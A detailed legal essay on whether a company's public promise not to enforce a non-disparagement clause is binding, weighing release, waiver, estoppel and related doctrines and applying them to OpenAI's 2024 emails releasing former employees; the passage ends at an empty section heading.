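# Whether an AI developer's public promise not to enforce a contract binds it

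## The ways a company can give up a contract right, and which it can take back

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids a person from criticising a company. Employers often include one in the agreement a worker signs when leaving, in return for severance pay or for shares the worker would otherwise lose. If the worker later criticises the company, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to order the worker to stop. Some agreements also let the company take back what it paid.

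Sometimes the company then announces that it will not use the clause. OpenAI emailed former employees in 2024 to release them from theirs, and Anthropic made its own public promise that year. The signed contract still contains the clause. A former employee who wants to speak needs to know whether the announcement had any legal effect or only described what the company's current managers intend to do. Those intentions could change if the managers leave, the company changes owners, or its relations with a particular critic sour.

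No court is known to have ruled on either promise, so the answer depends on general contract law, which in the United States is mostly state law. California law is the natural starting point because both companies are headquartered there, although a contract may choose another state's law. New York's highest court has dealt directly with taking a waiver back, and an old English case is still the standard account of promises to the public.

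The main obstacle is the requirement of consideration, meaning something given in exchange for a promise. Common-law courts normally refuse to enforce a promise without it, and a company that posts an announcement usually gets nothing from its former employees in return. Several exceptions appear in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practicing lawyers and academics. The Restatement is not legislation, but state courts often adopt its rules.

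Depending on its wording and on what happened around it, an announcement could be any of six things.

| Reading | Form | Consideration or reliance | Who can invoke it | Can the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release**: ends the other person's duty at once | In California, a writing given to the released person, or any form if that person gives something new for it | Neither, if in writing | The released person | No |
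| **Covenant not to sue**: a binding promise never to bring a claim on a right that continues to exist | A contract | Consideration | The other party, and others whom the covenant names | No, unless its terms allow it |
| **Waiver**: the intentional giving up of a known right | Words or conduct, unless the contract is stricter | Neither | The person whose performance the company excused | Yes, for the future, with notice and reasonable time |
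| **Amendment**: a change to the text of the contract | Agreement of both sides, normally written | Usually consideration; in New York a signed writing is enough | Either party | Only if the other party agrees |
| **Promissory estoppel**: enforcement of a promise because someone relied on it | A clear promise | Reliance | The person who relied | For the future, unless past reliance makes that unjust |
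| **Statement of intention**: an account of present plans | Any | Neither makes a difference without a promise | Nobody | Yes, at any time |

### Release, and whether a post can be one

A release protects the former employee most. Under California Civil Code section 1541 (reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*), a release extinguishes an obligation if the releasing party gives it for a new consideration, "or in writing, with or without new consideration". A company in California can therefore release a former employee in writing without getting anything in return, which leaves no duty for later management to revive. In *Pro Done, Inc. v. Teresa Basham & a* (2019), the New Hampshire Supreme Court likewise described a release as an "absolute extinguishment" of the obligation, citing section 284 of the Restatement, under which a release takes effect on delivery.

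The difficulty for a public post is that section 1541 requires the company to have "given" the release "to" the debtor or the released party. The reference to a released party is fairly new. LegalFix's *Section 1541* (2019) dates the present wording to 1 January 2019, and McGinity's drafting guide *Release Agreement (CA)* (2018) mentions only debtors and creditors. The newer wording fits a duty of silence better, since few people would call someone who owes silence a debtor.

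There is a respectable argument that a post qualifies, because it is in writing and section 1541 does not require the company to name each person or write to each one separately. A post addressed to "all former employees who signed a separation agreement" also leaves no doubt about who they are. But giving something to a person ordinarily means putting it in that person's hands, and the Restatement's delivery requirement supports that reading. A quotation in a newspaper, or an executive's reply in a forum thread, goes to whoever happens to read it.

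The wording is probably a bigger problem than the medium. McGinity, citing the 1932 California decision *Golden West Credit & Adjustment Co. v. Wilson*, advises that a written release without new consideration must expressly show an intent to extinguish the obligation. "You are released from the clause" shows that intent. "We will not enforce the clause" is about the company's future conduct, and it makes sense only if there is still something to enforce. A court could accept that a post was "given to" its readers and still find no release in it. An individual email that contains words of release avoids both problems.

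### Covenant not to sue, and promises made to everyone

In a covenant not to sue, the company promises never to bring a claim over the duty of silence, but the duty itself remains. Lawyers devised these covenants for debts owed jointly by several people. The law firm Weil's *Releases and Covenants Not to Sue* explains that, at common law, releasing one joint debtor released them all, so a creditor who wanted to settle with one promised not to sue that debtor instead. Courts later let the protected person use the covenant as a defence, because otherwise that person would have had to lose the creditor's lawsuit and then win a second one to recover the money.

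The effect of a promise not to sue depends heavily on how long the promise lasts. In *Perkins v. Gilman* (1829), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court treated a covenant never to sue as equivalent to a release, but held that a covenant not to sue for a limited time was no defence to a claim. Under section 285 of the Restatement, a limited promise does bar a suit while it lasts, but only a contract *never* to sue discharges the duty. A company that announces it "is not enforcing" a clause, without saying for how long, has not obviously promised never to enforce it.

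A covenant can also make the company liable for damages if it breaks it, which a release cannot. In the New Hampshire case, three siblings had sold their shares in a group of companies for about $750,000 each and signed a document containing both a release and a covenant not to sue. Six months later a buyer paid about $41.3 million for the group. The siblings sued another former owner, and the successor company, drawn in by subpoenas, sued them for breach of the covenant. The trial judge dismissed the company's claim, reasoning that a covenant can be used only as a defence. The New Hampshire Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that nobody can breach a release, because it is complete the moment it takes effect, but a covenant is a continuing promise, and damages for breaking it can include the cost of defending the forbidden lawsuit. The court acknowledged that many other courts disagree.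 In *Artvale* (1966), a federal appeals court, applying New York law among others, refused legal costs unless the covenant expressly provided for them or the suit was in obvious breach or bad faith. This disagreement matters in practice because defence costs are often what a former employee fears most.

But a covenant is a contract, so someone has to supply consideration for it. A company speaking to the public would most likely form a unilateral contract, which arises when somebody does what a promise asks for without first promising anything in return. The classic authority is the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, decided in December 1892 and reported in 1893. The company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball three times a day for two weeks, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its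 sincerity. Mrs Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza and claimed the money.

The company argued that its advertisement was a "mere puff", sales talk rather than a promise. Lord Justice Lindley rejected this because the advertisement said the company had deposited £1,000 to show its sincerity. The company also argued that no one can contract with the whole world. Lord Justice Bowen answered that it had made an *offer* to the world, which became a contract with anyone who performed the condition "on the faith of the advertisement". Mrs Carlill did not need to tell the company that she accepted, just as someone who searches for a lost dog after seeing a reward advertised does not need to write to the owner first, in Bowen's example. The judges also did not find the promise too vague to enforce. Lindley preferred to read the protection as lasting for a reasonable time after use,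 and Bowen as lasting only during use, but Mrs Carlill succeeded on either reading.

So a company can't defeat a former employee's claim just because it addressed its promise to nobody in particular. The employee will have more trouble showing consideration. The court found it in the inconvenience Mrs Carlill underwent at the company's request, and in the sales that public use of the ball would bring. A company that promises not to enforce a non-disparagement clause is not asking anyone to criticise it, and it gains little when they do. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* quotes a hypothetical closer to this situation, by the treatise writer Samuel Williston, in which a benevolent man tells a tramp to go round the corner and buy an overcoat on the man's credit. The walk inconveniences the tramp, but no reasonable person would think the man was asking for it in exchange for the coat. Williston's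 test is whether the act benefits the person who made the promise.

Under that test, people who did something the company wanted have a better claim to a unilateral contract. A recruit who joined because of the promise is one example. An employee who stayed, or who reported a safety concern after the company invited such reports, might be another. Most people who had already left the company would not meet the test.

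Unlike a finished contract, an offer can also be withdrawn before anyone accepts it. Bowen described the advertiser as liable to anyone who performs the condition "before it is retracted". Under section 36 of the Restatement, as set out in the University of Toledo's *Contracts in U.S. Common Law*, revocation likewise ends the power to accept. Section 46 requires an offer made by general notice to be withdrawn with equal publicity, if no better means of notice is reasonably available. A company that has its former employees' email addresses usually has a better means of notifying them.

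### Waiver, and how a company withdraws one

Waiver is the most natural description of a bare "we will not enforce". The Supreme Court of California has defined waiver as the intentional relinquishment of a known right. It has also held, citing Civil Code sections 3268 and 3513, that anyone may waive provisions of a law or a contract that exist for their own benefit, unless that would be against public policy. Section 3513, as FindLaw prints it, concerns "the advantage of a law", and section 3268, in Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009), concerns the Code's own rules about contracts. Neither section alone covers a private clause, but the court extended the principle to one. A clause that shields a company from criticism is for the company's benefit, so the company can waive it.

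The leading New York authority on whether a waiver lasts is the Court of Appeals' decision in *Nassau Trust Co. v. Montrose Concrete Products Corp.* (1982). Montrose had borrowed $300,000 on a mortgage, fallen behind, and signed an extension agreement that barred oral changes. It missed the new payments as well. In January 1979 a vice-president of the bank, Nassau Trust, wrote that Montrose had until the end of the month to pay a year's overdue property taxes and produce a signed contract to sell the property. According to Montrose's president, the same officer told him by phone not to worry about the letter, because the bank would waive any default until a sale to a competitor went through. The bank began foreclosure in March, and the competitor dropped out of the talks, expecting to get the property for less at auction.

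The court voted five to two to send the case to trial. Judge Meyer's opinion distinguishes modification, estoppel and waiver, which lawyers often confuse. A modification is an agreement, and neither side can undo it alone. An estoppel requires that one side relied on the other's words or conduct and was harmed as a result. A waiver is the voluntary abandonment of a known right, and it is less durable because it requires neither agreement nor reliance. The party who gave a waiver cannot withdraw it to the extent that it is "executed", meaning that events have already taken place under it. To the extent that it is "executory", meaning that it concerns future performance, that party can withdraw it by giving the other side notice and a reasonable time to perform. According to Montrose's evidence, the bank gave no notice except the lawsuit. The court did not decide whether the telephone promise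 was made, only that Montrose had a case to try.

In *Tri-Land Props., Inc. v. 115 W. 28th St. Corp.* (1997), the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court, held that even if the lender had waived its right to foreclose, its later letters withdrew the waiver by giving the borrowers clear notice and enough time to put matters right.

Under this rule, a company that has waived a duty of silence cannot later treat criticism made under the waiver as a breach, but it can, after giving notice, insist on silence from then on. An English court took a similar view of a different kind of public promise when it held that Moderna could revoke its pledge not to enforce certain patents.

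Two American texts further limit the power to withdraw a waiver. Section 2-209(5) of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a party retract a waiver of future performance by reasonable notification that the other party receives, unless retraction would be unjust because the other party has materially changed position in reliance on the waiver. The section governs sales of goods, so it applies to employment and severance agreements only by analogy. Section 84 of the Restatement has much the same rule for promises to perform despite the failure of a condition. Section 224, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach*, defines a condition as an uncertain event that must happen before performance falls due. A plain duty not to criticise is not a condition, so section 84 also applies to it only by analogy. It would apply more directly if the agreement made continued silence a condition of a later payment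 or of keeping shares. Justia's *2007 California Civil Code Part 4. Maxims Of Jurisprudence* (2007) includes a similar maxim in section 3512, "One must not change his purpose to the injury of another", but under section 3509 the maxims only help in applying the rest of the Code.

The contract may try to prevent informal waivers. In *Nassau Trust* the term against oral changes did not help the bank, because the majority read the relevant New York statute as covering modifications but not waivers. A broader term may be more effective. *Court Rejects Ratification And Estoppel Defenses Based On No-Waiver Provision In Agreement* (Eilender, Kissane and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York dispute over collateralized debt obligations in which the defendants pleaded ratification and estoppel. On 13 January 2026 the trial judge, Andrea Masley, refused them summary judgment because the agreement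 had a broad no-waiver provision. Many commercial agreements have a term under which only a signed writing counts as a waiver. A former employee whose contract has such a term would have to argue that a post on the company's website, or a message from an executive's account, is a signed writing.

Judge Jasen, dissenting in *Nassau Trust*, feared that the decision would leave lenders unable to protect themselves against invented claims of an oral waiver. That concern has little force when the company's promise is still on its website. His other objection is more relevant to such a promise. He thought the bank's letter gave notice that any earlier leniency was over, and a company could argue the same about a later announcement that qualifies its first one.

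### Amendment

An amendment removes or rewrites the clause, and the company needs the other side's consent to put it back. In California, section 1698 of the Civil Code (Justia, *2007 California Civil Code Chapter 3. Modification And Cancellation*, 2007) allows the parties to modify a written contract by another written contract, by an oral agreement to the extent they have carried it out, or, unless the contract provides otherwise, by an oral agreement with new consideration. Each method requires an agreement. A company's post that no former employee has answered is hard to describe as one, even though hardly anybody would refuse the change. The company can easily fix this by sending each person a short amendment to countersign.

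New York's consideration requirement is less strict. Under section 5-1103 of its General Obligations Law, any "agreement, promise or undertaking" to modify or discharge a contract needs no consideration if it is in writing and signed by the party it binds or by that party's agent. The word "promise" could help a former employee whose contract is under New York law, since it covers more than two-sided agreements. The company would still need to have signed a statement whose words change or end the obligation.

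### Promissory estoppel

If the company's words amount to a promise but there is no release, consideration or agreed amendment, promissory estoppel may still make the promise binding. Section 90 of the Restatement, in the text at Open Casebook, requires that the company should reasonably have expected the promise to induce somebody to act or hold back from acting, that the promise did so, and that a court can avoid injustice only by enforcing it. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, which is close to the present problem, a lender promises not to foreclose for a specified time and the landowner then improves the land. The promise binds the lender until the time is up.

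The California Court of Appeal considered such a promise in *Garcia v. World Savings, FSB* (2010). The Garcias were behind on a home loan, and their mortgage broker was arranging a loan against another property they owned to pay the $26,596.37 the lender had quoted to clear the default. The broker said that on 27 August 2007 a manager in the lender's foreclosure department told him the manager had the "final say-so" and would extend the sale date if the new loan could close in the first week of September. The lender's trustee sold the house on 30 August. The Garcias, unaware of the sale, closed the new loan on 7 September, and the lender returned their cheque.

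Their contract claim failed because they had offered the lender only what they already owed it, which is not consideration. But the court revived their promissory estoppel claim, because taking out an expensive loan secured on other property was enough reliance, even though the lender gained nothing from it. The preliminary papers for that loan listed an interest rate of 13 per cent and a $25,000 origination fee. As in *Nassau Trust*, the ruling only let the case go forward.

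Under the court's reasoning, the promise must be clear and unambiguous, and a former employee relying on it may not use outside evidence to explain an ambiguity. This rule is stricter than the one for ordinary contracts. A conditional promise can still be clear. A company's promise not to enforce its clause against a certain kind of criticism therefore does not fail because it is conditional, but it may fail if it is unclear which criticism it covers. Section 1698's requirement of a written modification does not defeat the promise either, because the section itself allows for estoppel.

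The lender argued that the Garcias had not relied on the August promise because they had begun refinancing before it was made. The court replied that starting an application does not prove they would have finished it. A former employee who drafted an article before the company's announcement and published it afterwards could make the same argument. Someone who would have spoken anyway has a weaker case, and someone who never heard of the promise has almost no case. A New York court ruled in 2009 against defendants who cited *Nassau Trust*, because letters and a pre-negotiation agreement undercut their claim that they had been misled. A disclaimer in a company's announcement could weaken a former employee's claim in a similar way.

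It is uncertain whether criticism alone counts as the right sort of reliance. Californian courts ask for a "substantial change of position", and a single social media post does not look like much of one. The law should probably look at what the speaker stands to lose. If a person would owe damages or lose shares for breaching the clause, then speaking in reliance on the company's promise is a serious step, and one the company should have foreseen, since its promise was only about speaking.

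The protection may also be partial. Section 90 of the Restatement lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires". In one of the Restatement's examples, a would-be radio dealer spends $1,150 preparing for a franchise that never comes, and recovers the $1,150 but not the lost profits. If a critic is sued, the obvious remedy is for the court to refuse to enforce the contract against what the critic said in reliance on the promise. The court need not protect everything the critic says later.

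### Statement of intention

An announcement that promises nothing is the weakest of these. A company that says "We have no plans to enforce these clauses" may be telling the truth at the time, but it can still decide to enforce them later.

Courts sometimes struggle to tell a promise from a general statement about the future. In *Harvey v. Dow* (2008), also in Open Casebook, parents in Maine had long said that their daughter would have some of the family land one day. After she spent about $200,000 building a house on it, they declined to give her a deed. The trial judge found only general statements about the future, too indefinite to enforce. Maine's highest court set the judgment aside because the judge had not considered what the parents did as well as what they said. The father had agreed to the site and done much of the construction himself. By the same reasoning, if a company made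 a vague announcement and then told individuals who asked that they were free to speak, that conduct could turn the announcement into a promise.

A company is less likely to give up a contract right by inaction alone. *Equitable Estoppel*, a set of lecture notes by Harder, describes two Supreme Court of Canada decisions that show the difference. In *Conwest* (1963), the owner of some mining claims implied that a deadline could move, the other side carried on in that belief, and the court stopped the owner from going back to the original date. In *John Burrows* (1968), a lender accepted eleven late payments in eighteen months, then demanded the whole $42,000 at once after another late payment. The court allowed it. A promise about future defaults was "a great deal to infer" from the lender's patience, in the words of a judgment that the court quoted. On this approach, a company does not promise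 anything merely by never enforcing its non-disparagement clauses.

### One promise and two criticisms

Suppose a valid clause with no end date binds a former employee. On day 0 the company posts that it will not enforce the clause against any former employee, and this employee reads the post. On day 90 the employee publishes a criticism. On day 180 the company withdraws its promise in an email, which the employee reads at once. On day 200 the employee publishes another criticism.

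| Reading of the day-0 post | Criticism on day 90 | Criticism on day 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Protected | Protected |
| Covenant not to sue | Protected | Protected |
| Waiver | Protected | Unprotected, if 20 days was reasonable notice |
| Amendment | Protected | Protected |
| Promissory estoppel | Protected, if the employee spoke because of the promise | Usually unprotected |
| Statement of intention | Unprotected | Unprotected |

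The entries for release, covenant and amendment assume that the post met the requirements for each, which is doubtful on these facts. The employee gave nothing for the promise and signed nothing, and the words "will not enforce" are weak evidence that the company intended to extinguish its right. If a court instead treated the post as an offer like the one in *Carlill*, the result would depend on the offer's terms. An offer of immunity for each criticism would protect the employee on day 90 but not on day 180. An offer of permanent immunity to anyone who, for example, took a job at the company would cover both dates for a person who joined while the offer was open.

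Under waiver, the argument will be over whether 20 days is enough notice. Someone who posts on social media can stop without any preparation, so a day or two might be enough. An author whose book is already at the printer's would need longer, and the rule against unjust retraction could hold the company to its waiver for that book. It is also unclear whether the company could sue over the day-90 article if it is still online on day 200. The company could not sue over the article's publication, because the waiver was in force then, but it might argue that keeping the article up after day 180 is a new act.

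Promissory estoppel can similarly protect an employee after the company withdraws its promise, if the employee relied on the promise before then. If an employee relied on the promise in giving up a job on day 100 to make a documentary about the company, a court could find it unjust to enforce the clause against the finished film, whether it comes out on day 170 or day 200. An employee who knows the company has withdrawn the promise cannot reasonably rely on it when writing something new.

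All of this depends on the day 180 email. If the company had only deleted its post, a former employee who missed the deletion would have received no notice, and under the New York rule the waiver would still have been in force on day 200.

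## OpenAI's release of former employees from non-disparagement clauses

OpenAI made its promise several times between May and August 2024, worded differently each time, and its emails to former employees did not all match. Two people who signed nearly the same clause could therefore have quite different protection today, depending mostly on the wording of the email each received, if they received one.

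### What departing employees signed

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Piper wrote that it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging its existence would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the ownership stake they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

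Five days later Vox published documents including a letter to a resigning employee and the exit agreement, OpenAI's *General Release* (2024). OpenAI paid its staff partly in units of a holding company, and in the letter it told the employee to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep any vested units. Under the agreement, the employee releases OpenAI from legal claims and takes on several new duties in return for keeping the vested units.

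Under the non-disparagement clause in paragraph 14, the employee agrees not to make "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone about OpenAI or its officers, employees, investors and affiliates, in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause has no end date and no exception for true statements. But one person who signed it later wrote that they had assumed it did not cover reasonable or factual criticism. The same paragraph forbids the employee to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors.

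Paragraph 10 requires the employee to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. An employee who breaks these duties owes OpenAI damages under paragraph 11, and OpenAI can also recover the units and its legal costs. The agreement still allows employees to give information to government agencies and exercise any rights under federal labour law that a contract cannot remove.

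Employees had seven days to sign the agreement before it lapsed, and Vox found that OpenAI resisted requests for more time. OpenAI told one person who asked for two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity". After another refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling that person's units and warned instead that people who did not sign could not take part in tender offers, which private companies occasionally organise so that staff can sell their equity.

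Paragraph 23 of the agreement applies California law to all of its terms, so California's rules on releases, waivers and modifications determine how OpenAI's later promises affect it. Under paragraph 20, disputes go to private arbitration in San Francisco, also under California law, though either side can ask a court for an injunction. An arbitrator could therefore rule on OpenAI's promise without the public learning of it.

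The units are more complicated because their terms are in separate documents, including OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas is a Delaware company, so an attempt to cancel someone's units could raise questions of Delaware law even though California law governs the duty of silence.

### What OpenAI announced

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the first Vox report in a post on X on 18 May. The company gave the press a statement on 22 May and wrote to former employees the next day. Bloomberg, which saw the message, reported on it in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

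On 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman, asking him to confirm that OpenAI "will not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements for current and former employees" (letter on the US Senate website, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July (NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, 2024). On 1 August another senator, Chuck Grassley, demanded proof that OpenAI was not silencing its staff. Altman and a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, responded that day, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprinted Washington Post story.

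| Date in 2024 | Statement | On the non-disparagement clause | On vested equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Altman's post | An offer to help people worried about an agreement they had signed | OpenAI will not take it back "if people do not sign a separation agreement" |
| 22 May | Statement to the press | "we're releasing former employees", unless the clause was mutual | OpenAI "never will take away vested equity" |
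| 23 May | Message to former employees | Wording varied between recipients | OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel" it |
| 31 July | Kwon's letter to the senators | OpenAI will not enforce it, unless it was mutual | OpenAI will not cancel it |
| 1 August | Altman's post and Bourgeois's comment | OpenAI "voided" it in May | OpenAI also "voided" its right to cancel |

Altman's first post was an apology about equity and did not free anybody to criticise OpenAI. Read strictly, it protected people who had refused to sign the agreement, but not people who had signed and might now break it. His statement that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" was broader. He also wrote that he had not known about the equity provision, though Vox found his signature on the holding company's April 2023 documents, which gave the company wide powers over former employees' units.

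OpenAI's statement of 22 May was the first to use the word "releasing". In the version that Quartz printed, the company said "we'll release former employees", which puts the release in the future. Both versions were addressed to journalists, but in California a written release has to be given to the person it frees. OpenAI added that it would communicate the message to former employees, which suggests that it meant the emails to release them and the press statement only to announce the release.

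Kwon's reply to the senators two months later was weaker in form, because it said only that OpenAI would not enforce the clauses, not that they had ended. A former employee could still try to use the letter to hold OpenAI to that promise. Under section 90 of the Restatement, reliance by a third person, not just by the recipient, can make a promise binding. The senators had asked about former employees, so OpenAI should have expected former employees to hear the answer.

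Altman and Bourgeois used "voided" to describe something OpenAI had already done, not to promise anything for the future. The description is accurate only if the clauses no longer have any effect. Section 623 of California's Evidence Code stops a party to a lawsuit from contradicting its own earlier statement if it deliberately led someone else to believe the statement and act on it. A former employee who read Altman's August post and then published a criticism could rely on that rule without showing that the post contained a promise.

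The post is not a safe source for everything, however. Bourgeois told the Washington Post, in the story that the Press Herald reprinted, that OpenAI had voided the provisions for "all current and former employees", but a day earlier Kwon's letter to five senators had kept the exception for mutual clauses. A court deciding what OpenAI had done in May would probably give the letter more weight because it was a considered reply.

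None of the statements fully settled the worry about equity. The senators had asked OpenAI to commit to removing other terms that it could use against critics, including the power to exclude people from tender offers. OpenAI answered by repeating that it would not cancel vested equity, but vested units are worth very little to someone who can never sell them. In May the company had told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change", but this was only a statement of intention. The exit agreement also lets OpenAI "recover" units from someone who breaches it. A promise not to "cancel" units does not literally cover this, though few judges would be receptive to a company that relied on the difference.

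### What the emails gave their recipients

Former employees commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from late May 2024 on the discussion forum LessWrong, compared the emails they had received and reported three wordings.

The first of the three statements was that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". It is the broadest, because it applies to every term, including the duty to keep the agreement secret. It is also the weakest, because taken literally it only states an intention and leaves every duty in place.

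The recipient can reasonably argue that the email was a waiver and not just a statement of OpenAI's current plans. A company does not usually write to its former employees one by one just to tell them its current plans, and OpenAI sent these emails the day after it told the press that it was "releasing" people. If the email was a waiver, OpenAI could probably withdraw it for later criticism by giving notice.

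The first wording is harder to read as a release because it does not expressly end any obligation. Since the state Supreme Court's decision in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. G. W. Thomas Drayage & Rigging Co.* (1968), California courts have accepted outside evidence about what a document means. Altman's later use of "voided" would be good evidence for the employee. But courts accept such evidence only if the words could have the proposed meaning, which is doubtful here.

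The second wording is much better for the employee. OpenAI wrote that it "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" in the agreements. This is a written release sent to the person it frees, so it needs no consideration under section 1541 of the Civil Code. A cautious lawyer would have preferred "hereby releases", since "is releasing" could describe an unfinished process. But OpenAI mentioned no further step, so the email is most naturally read as the release itself, which would end the duty not to disparage.

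This email covered less, though. As its recipient noted, it released the two kinds of provision it named "but nothing else", so the secrecy term remained in force. It is less clear whether the email released the ban on interfering with OpenAI's business relationships. The LessWrong post at first described that ban as covering anything that might harm the company's business, which would include a good deal of criticism. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, thought it was only meant to stop people from taking those relationships for themselves. The 2024 agreement refers to "non-solicitation" obligations but has no separate clause on soliciting, so OpenAI probably used that name for the ban on interference, in which case the release covers it. Whether it does would matter if the ban is broader than Hilton thought.

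The third email apparently went to Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Barnes, OpenAI would release the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions in the general release, but said only that it "does not intend to enforce" similar provisions in other documents Barnes had signed. If OpenAI's own words were "is releasing", those duties in the general release have ended. If they were "will release", Barnes had a promise of a release, which does not bind OpenAI without consideration or reliance.

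The argument that OpenAI also released the duties in the other documents is weaker than it would be if OpenAI had written "does not intend to enforce" throughout. When a company uses that phrase about one document and "release" about another in the same email, a court will tend to assume that it meant two different things. OpenAI might have had an innocent reason for the difference, such as not knowing exactly what else Barnes had signed, but that would not turn the weaker phrase into a release.

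None of the three emails changed former employees' confidentiality obligations. Employees sign a separate agreement to protect OpenAI's confidential information when they join, and the exit agreement keeps it in full force. Barnes thought confidentiality limited safety criticism more than the non-disparagement clause did, because it covers anything a person learned by working inside the company. On that view, a release from the non-disparagement clause mainly frees people to comment on what is already public. Barnes also mentioned pressures that no release can remove, such as the risk that a laboratory would become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.

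### Whether the emails needed two signatures

Barnes raised an objection that could apply to everyone who received an email. Under paragraph 19, the exit agreement can only be "amended or modified by a writing signed by the Parties", but OpenAI had sent an informal email that the employee never signed. If that requirement covers what OpenAI did, the emails might have had no legal effect.

The objection fails against a true release, because a release ends an obligation without amending the contract, and section 1541 does not require the released person's signature. OpenAI could reply that removing one duty while keeping the others is effectively an amendment. But section 1541 refers to extinguishing "an obligation", not a whole contract, so it seems to allow a company to release one duty at a time.

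A waiver should survive too. The best evidence is the next sentence of paragraph 19, which provides that a waiver of one provision does not waive any other "unless expressly so indicated otherwise". The drafters clearly had waivers in mind, and they did not require a signature for them as they had for amendments. Section 1698 of California's Civil Code also supports this conclusion, because it preserves the rules of law on "waiver of a provision of a written contract".

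The objection is strongest if the email is an attempted amendment. Section 1698 requires both parties to agree, and paragraph 19 also requires both to sign. An email can carry a valid electronic signature in California, but a typed name at the bottom is not always enough. In *J.B.B. Investment Partners, Ltd. v. Fair* (2014), the California Court of Appeal refused to enforce a settlement against a man who had answered an offer by email and typed his name, because the evidence did not show that he meant the name as a formal signature. A former employee who read OpenAI's email and did nothing has not signed anything.

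Even then, the employee can argue that the parties waived the clause requiring signed changes. In *Biren v. Equality Emergency Medical Group, Inc.* (2002), the California Court of Appeal accepted that parties can waive such a clause by their conduct if the evidence shows that they intended to. OpenAI's conduct in 2024 would be strong evidence of that intent. It emailed its former employees, never asked them to countersign, and then told senators and the public that the matter was dealt with. To rely on the clause, OpenAI would also have to argue that its own message was invalid because it had not signed it properly, and the estoppel rules exist largely to stop that sort of argument.

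English law is stricter, as the UK Supreme Court showed in *Rock Advertising Ltd v MWB Business Exchange Centres Ltd* (2018). Rock occupied offices in London under a licence from MWB, which required any variation to be in writing and signed on behalf of both companies. Rock fell more than £12,000 behind on its payments. Its director proposed a new payment schedule, and the trial judge found that MWB's credit controller had agreed to it by telephone. MWB nevertheless locked Rock out and sued for the arrears. The Court of Appeal thought the telephone agreement was valid, reasoning that people who can agree to a formality can also agree to drop it. The Supreme Court disagreed and restored the trial judge's ruling for MWB.

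Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, saw good commercial reasons for such clauses. They prevent people from undermining a written contract with claims about informal conversations, and they help a company control which of its staff can change its contracts. A person who has acted on an informal variation might still be able to rely on estoppel, but Sumption required words or conduct that unequivocally represented the variation as valid despite its informality, and "something more" than the informal promise itself. Lord Briggs reached the same result on narrower grounds. He would have let the parties drop the requirement without a signed document, provided they did so expressly or by necessary implication.

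Under the English rule, an unsigned email from OpenAI could not have amended the exit agreement. The former employee would have to rely on estoppel, and Altman's statement that OpenAI had "voided" the terms might well be the "something more" that Sumption required. His reasons for the rule don't fit the OpenAI case very well. The emails exist, so nobody has to reconstruct a telephone call, and OpenAI could not easily blame a junior employee for exceeding their authority after its chief strategy officer had said much the same to the Senate. Someone whose agreement is under English law should still ask OpenAI for a signed document. For the agreements under California law, the two-signature rule is probably not a serious obstacle.

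### People the emails did not cover

OpenAI's largest deliberate exception was for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. The exception makes some sense, because although OpenAI could have released these former employees without asking them, it would still have been bound not to disparage people who were free to disparage it. Ending both promises requires both sides to agree.

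It is not known how many people have mutual clauses. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that they included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. Hilton guessed that they were the people who had left to found Anthropic and perhaps a few other senior staff. If this is right, the exception covers few people, but they include some whose opinion of OpenAI the public might most want to hear.

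A second group seems to have missed out for a more ordinary reason. According to Piper, people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive an email, but OpenAI's human resources department reliably released them if they asked. Anyone who neither received an email nor asked has no individual release and has to rely on the public statements, which may or may not amount to a waiver or a binding promise. One employee who was at OpenAI in 2017 explained that it was then purely a non-profit and gave its staff no equity, so the employee's exit agreement contained no threat to take any back. People in that position instead risk a claim for damages or an injunction.

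The same early employee did get an email releasing them from the non-disparagement clause, but thought the secrecy term still prevented them from acknowledging that the clause had existed. They could not see how to say they had been released without revealing the clause, so at first they said nothing in public. They then wrote back to human resources for permission to disclose the old clause, and OpenAI gave it.

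The employee later wondered whether they had been "unusually cautious or pedantic", but the wording of the 2024 agreement gave them good reason to ask. Paragraph 10 makes the agreement's terms confidential, and saying that OpenAI has lifted the non-disparagement clause discloses one of them. Under paragraph 19, waiving one provision does not waive another unless the company expressly says so, and an email that names only non-disparagement and non-solicitation does not expressly waive secrecy. People who got the first wording were better off on this point, because OpenAI had told them it did not intend to enforce any part of the agreement. OpenAI could have solved the problem by adding a sentence about secrecy to every email.

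### How many people OpenAI released

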